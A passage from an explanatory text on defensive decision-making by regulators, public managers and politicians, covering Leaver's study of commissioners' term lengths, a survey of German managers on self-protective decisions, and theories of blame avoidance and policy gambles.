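Able and less able commissioners both get 50% if they do nothing. The able commissioner gains by opening the review, but the less able one would do better to leave the company alone, even though a review is more likely than not to be right. If less able commissioners never opened reviews, however, observers would take every review as proof of ability, and less able commissioners would then gain by opening one. In equilibrium, they open only some of the reviews they should.

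Commissioners with long terms have more time to enjoy the results of a good decision before they need another job, so reputation should matter less to them. Leaver's theory therefore predicts that commissions with longer terms will open more reviews when costs are falling. The theory of regulatory capture, in which companies win officials over with favours, predicts that they will open fewer, because a long term gives the two sides time to build a corrupt relationship.

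Leaver tested these predictions on 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen the most, and there was no effect for those whose costs had risen the most. Household electricity prices were also lower where terms were longer.

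A rougher comparison uses the five states that changed their terms, mostly by shortening them. In those states, the share of companies facing a review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In states that kept long terms, it fell from 57% to 25%. The extra drop of 26 points narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and five states is a very small sample.

The saving to customers was probably smaller than Leaver suggests. An extra year was associated with a price reduction of 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Leaver converts to about $20 a year for each household. To save that much, a household would have to use around 30,800 kilowatt-hours a year, about three times a typical American figure. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours would save about $7.

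The records also don't consistently show whether the commission or the company requested a review, so Leaver had to count all reviews and adjust for companies' likely reasons for seeking one. Commissioners with longer terms may also behave differently because they know more about the industry. Still, the results are strong evidence against capture, and miscalculation or a fixed dislike of risk don't easily explain the pattern. Governments that shorten officials' terms to prevent corruption may be making them more timid.

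### Managers who admit to defensive decisions

Leaver inferred commissioners' motives from their actions, whereas Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked officials directly in *C. Y. A* ("cover your ass"), a survey of 950 managers in a large German public administration. The survey defined a defensive decision as one that protects the decision-maker instead of doing what is best for the organisation, and asked managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component.

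The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one defensive decision, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive. Since these managers knew which option they thought was better, miscalculation cannot explain why they rejected it.

Artinger and colleagues consider the figures conservative, because people tend to under-report their own failings and senior managers with something to hide may not have forwarded the survey. But the question opened with a statement that such decisions are frequent, which may have made managers more willing to admit to some. A "defensive component" could also be a minor consideration in an otherwise sound decision.

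Fear that a bold choice would fail was only one of the motives in the managers' examples. Of 298 usable examples, 35% concerned avoiding conflict and 19% giving in to superiors. To avoid a confrontation, one manager did not move a senior colleague who was harming the service. Another hired an internal candidate under pressure, despite thinking an outsider would do the job better. Other examples involved a lack of staff or motivation. A manager who puts up with bad computer support to avoid the effort of replacing it is more like the managers Bertrand and Mullainathan described, who prefer a quiet life, than like Keynes's cautious investor.

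Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams tried to learn from mistakes instead of looking for a culprit. The correlation was moderate (−0.31) and does not show which came first, since a manager who often acts defensively may also see colleagues as hostile. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, partly addressed this with an experiment in which 315 managers at a large organisation responded to imaginary scenarios. Defensive choices increased only when the team was an unsafe place to admit mistakes and the leader also lacked authenticity. The researchers estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue, but they describe this as a first estimate.

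Officials may have more to lose than their reputations. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, describes officials who avoid useful decisions, or make none at all, for fear of personal loss. Where courts can make officials pay for mistakes, insurance might make them bolder without changing what anyone thinks of them. Comparing insured and uninsured officials could show how much of their caution comes from fear of losing money.

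### Politicians who avoid blame and politicians who gamble

Politicians answer to voters, who may react to losses more strongly than to gains. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the American political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians therefore care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. A reform that gives 60 people $100 each and takes $100 each from 40 others produces a net gain, but if the losers are twice as likely to vote on the issue, it loses 80 votes for every 60 it wins.

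Weaver described several ways for politicians to protect themselves. They can keep a painful choice off the agenda, pass it to somebody else, find a scapegoat, or agree with their opponents to act together so that voters cannot single anyone out. Automatic rules, such as a formula that raises pensions with prices, spare them a vote each year. Managers in companies and public bodies can similarly hire consultants to back a decision they have already made, which, as Artinger and colleagues point out, gives them a scapegoat if it fails.

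Officials can also avoid blame by taking action. One strategy Weaver describes is to spend more money on a failing policy so that nobody suffers a visible loss. A politician who delegates a decision passes the fear of blame to the official who receives it, which may help explain why agencies like the FDA are so sensitive to criticism.

Another line of theory predicts recklessness rather than caution. *Policy Gambles* (Majumdar and Mukand, 2004) shows that a government concerned about re-election may start a new policy even when both it and the voters know the policy will probably fail. The government may then refuse to learn from experience and continue a policy it should drop.

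Invented figures show how both mistakes can arise. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of re-election if it does nothing, 90% if a bold reform succeeds and 20% if the reform fails. A reform with a 20% chance of success raises its chance of re-election to 34% (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20), so it goes ahead. A year later, new evidence cuts the reform's chance of success to 10%. Abandoning it would amount to admitting failure and leave the government with a 20% chance of re-election, whereas continuing gives it 27%. Either way, the public has lost a year. This resembles gambling for resurrection, but here the government also continues after the odds have worsened.

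Kundu (2016), in *Policy Reputation and Political Accountability*, finds that politicians may stick with an inefficient policy even when changing it would cost almost nothing. In the model, concern for a policy's reputation also does some good, because it makes politicians work harder to show that the policy is effective. These papers are theoretical and do not measure how often real governments behave this way, but they do explain how a politician and a civil servant who both fear looking incompetent could want opposite things. A civil servant can often keep the job by leaving matters alone, while a politician who has achieved nothing may have little to offer voters against a promising rival. Fu and Li (2014) give the example of Gordon Brown, who lost a reputation for economic competence during the financial crisis and then lost office as Britain's prime minister. One critic attributed this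 to a mixture of bad luck and worse misjudgement.
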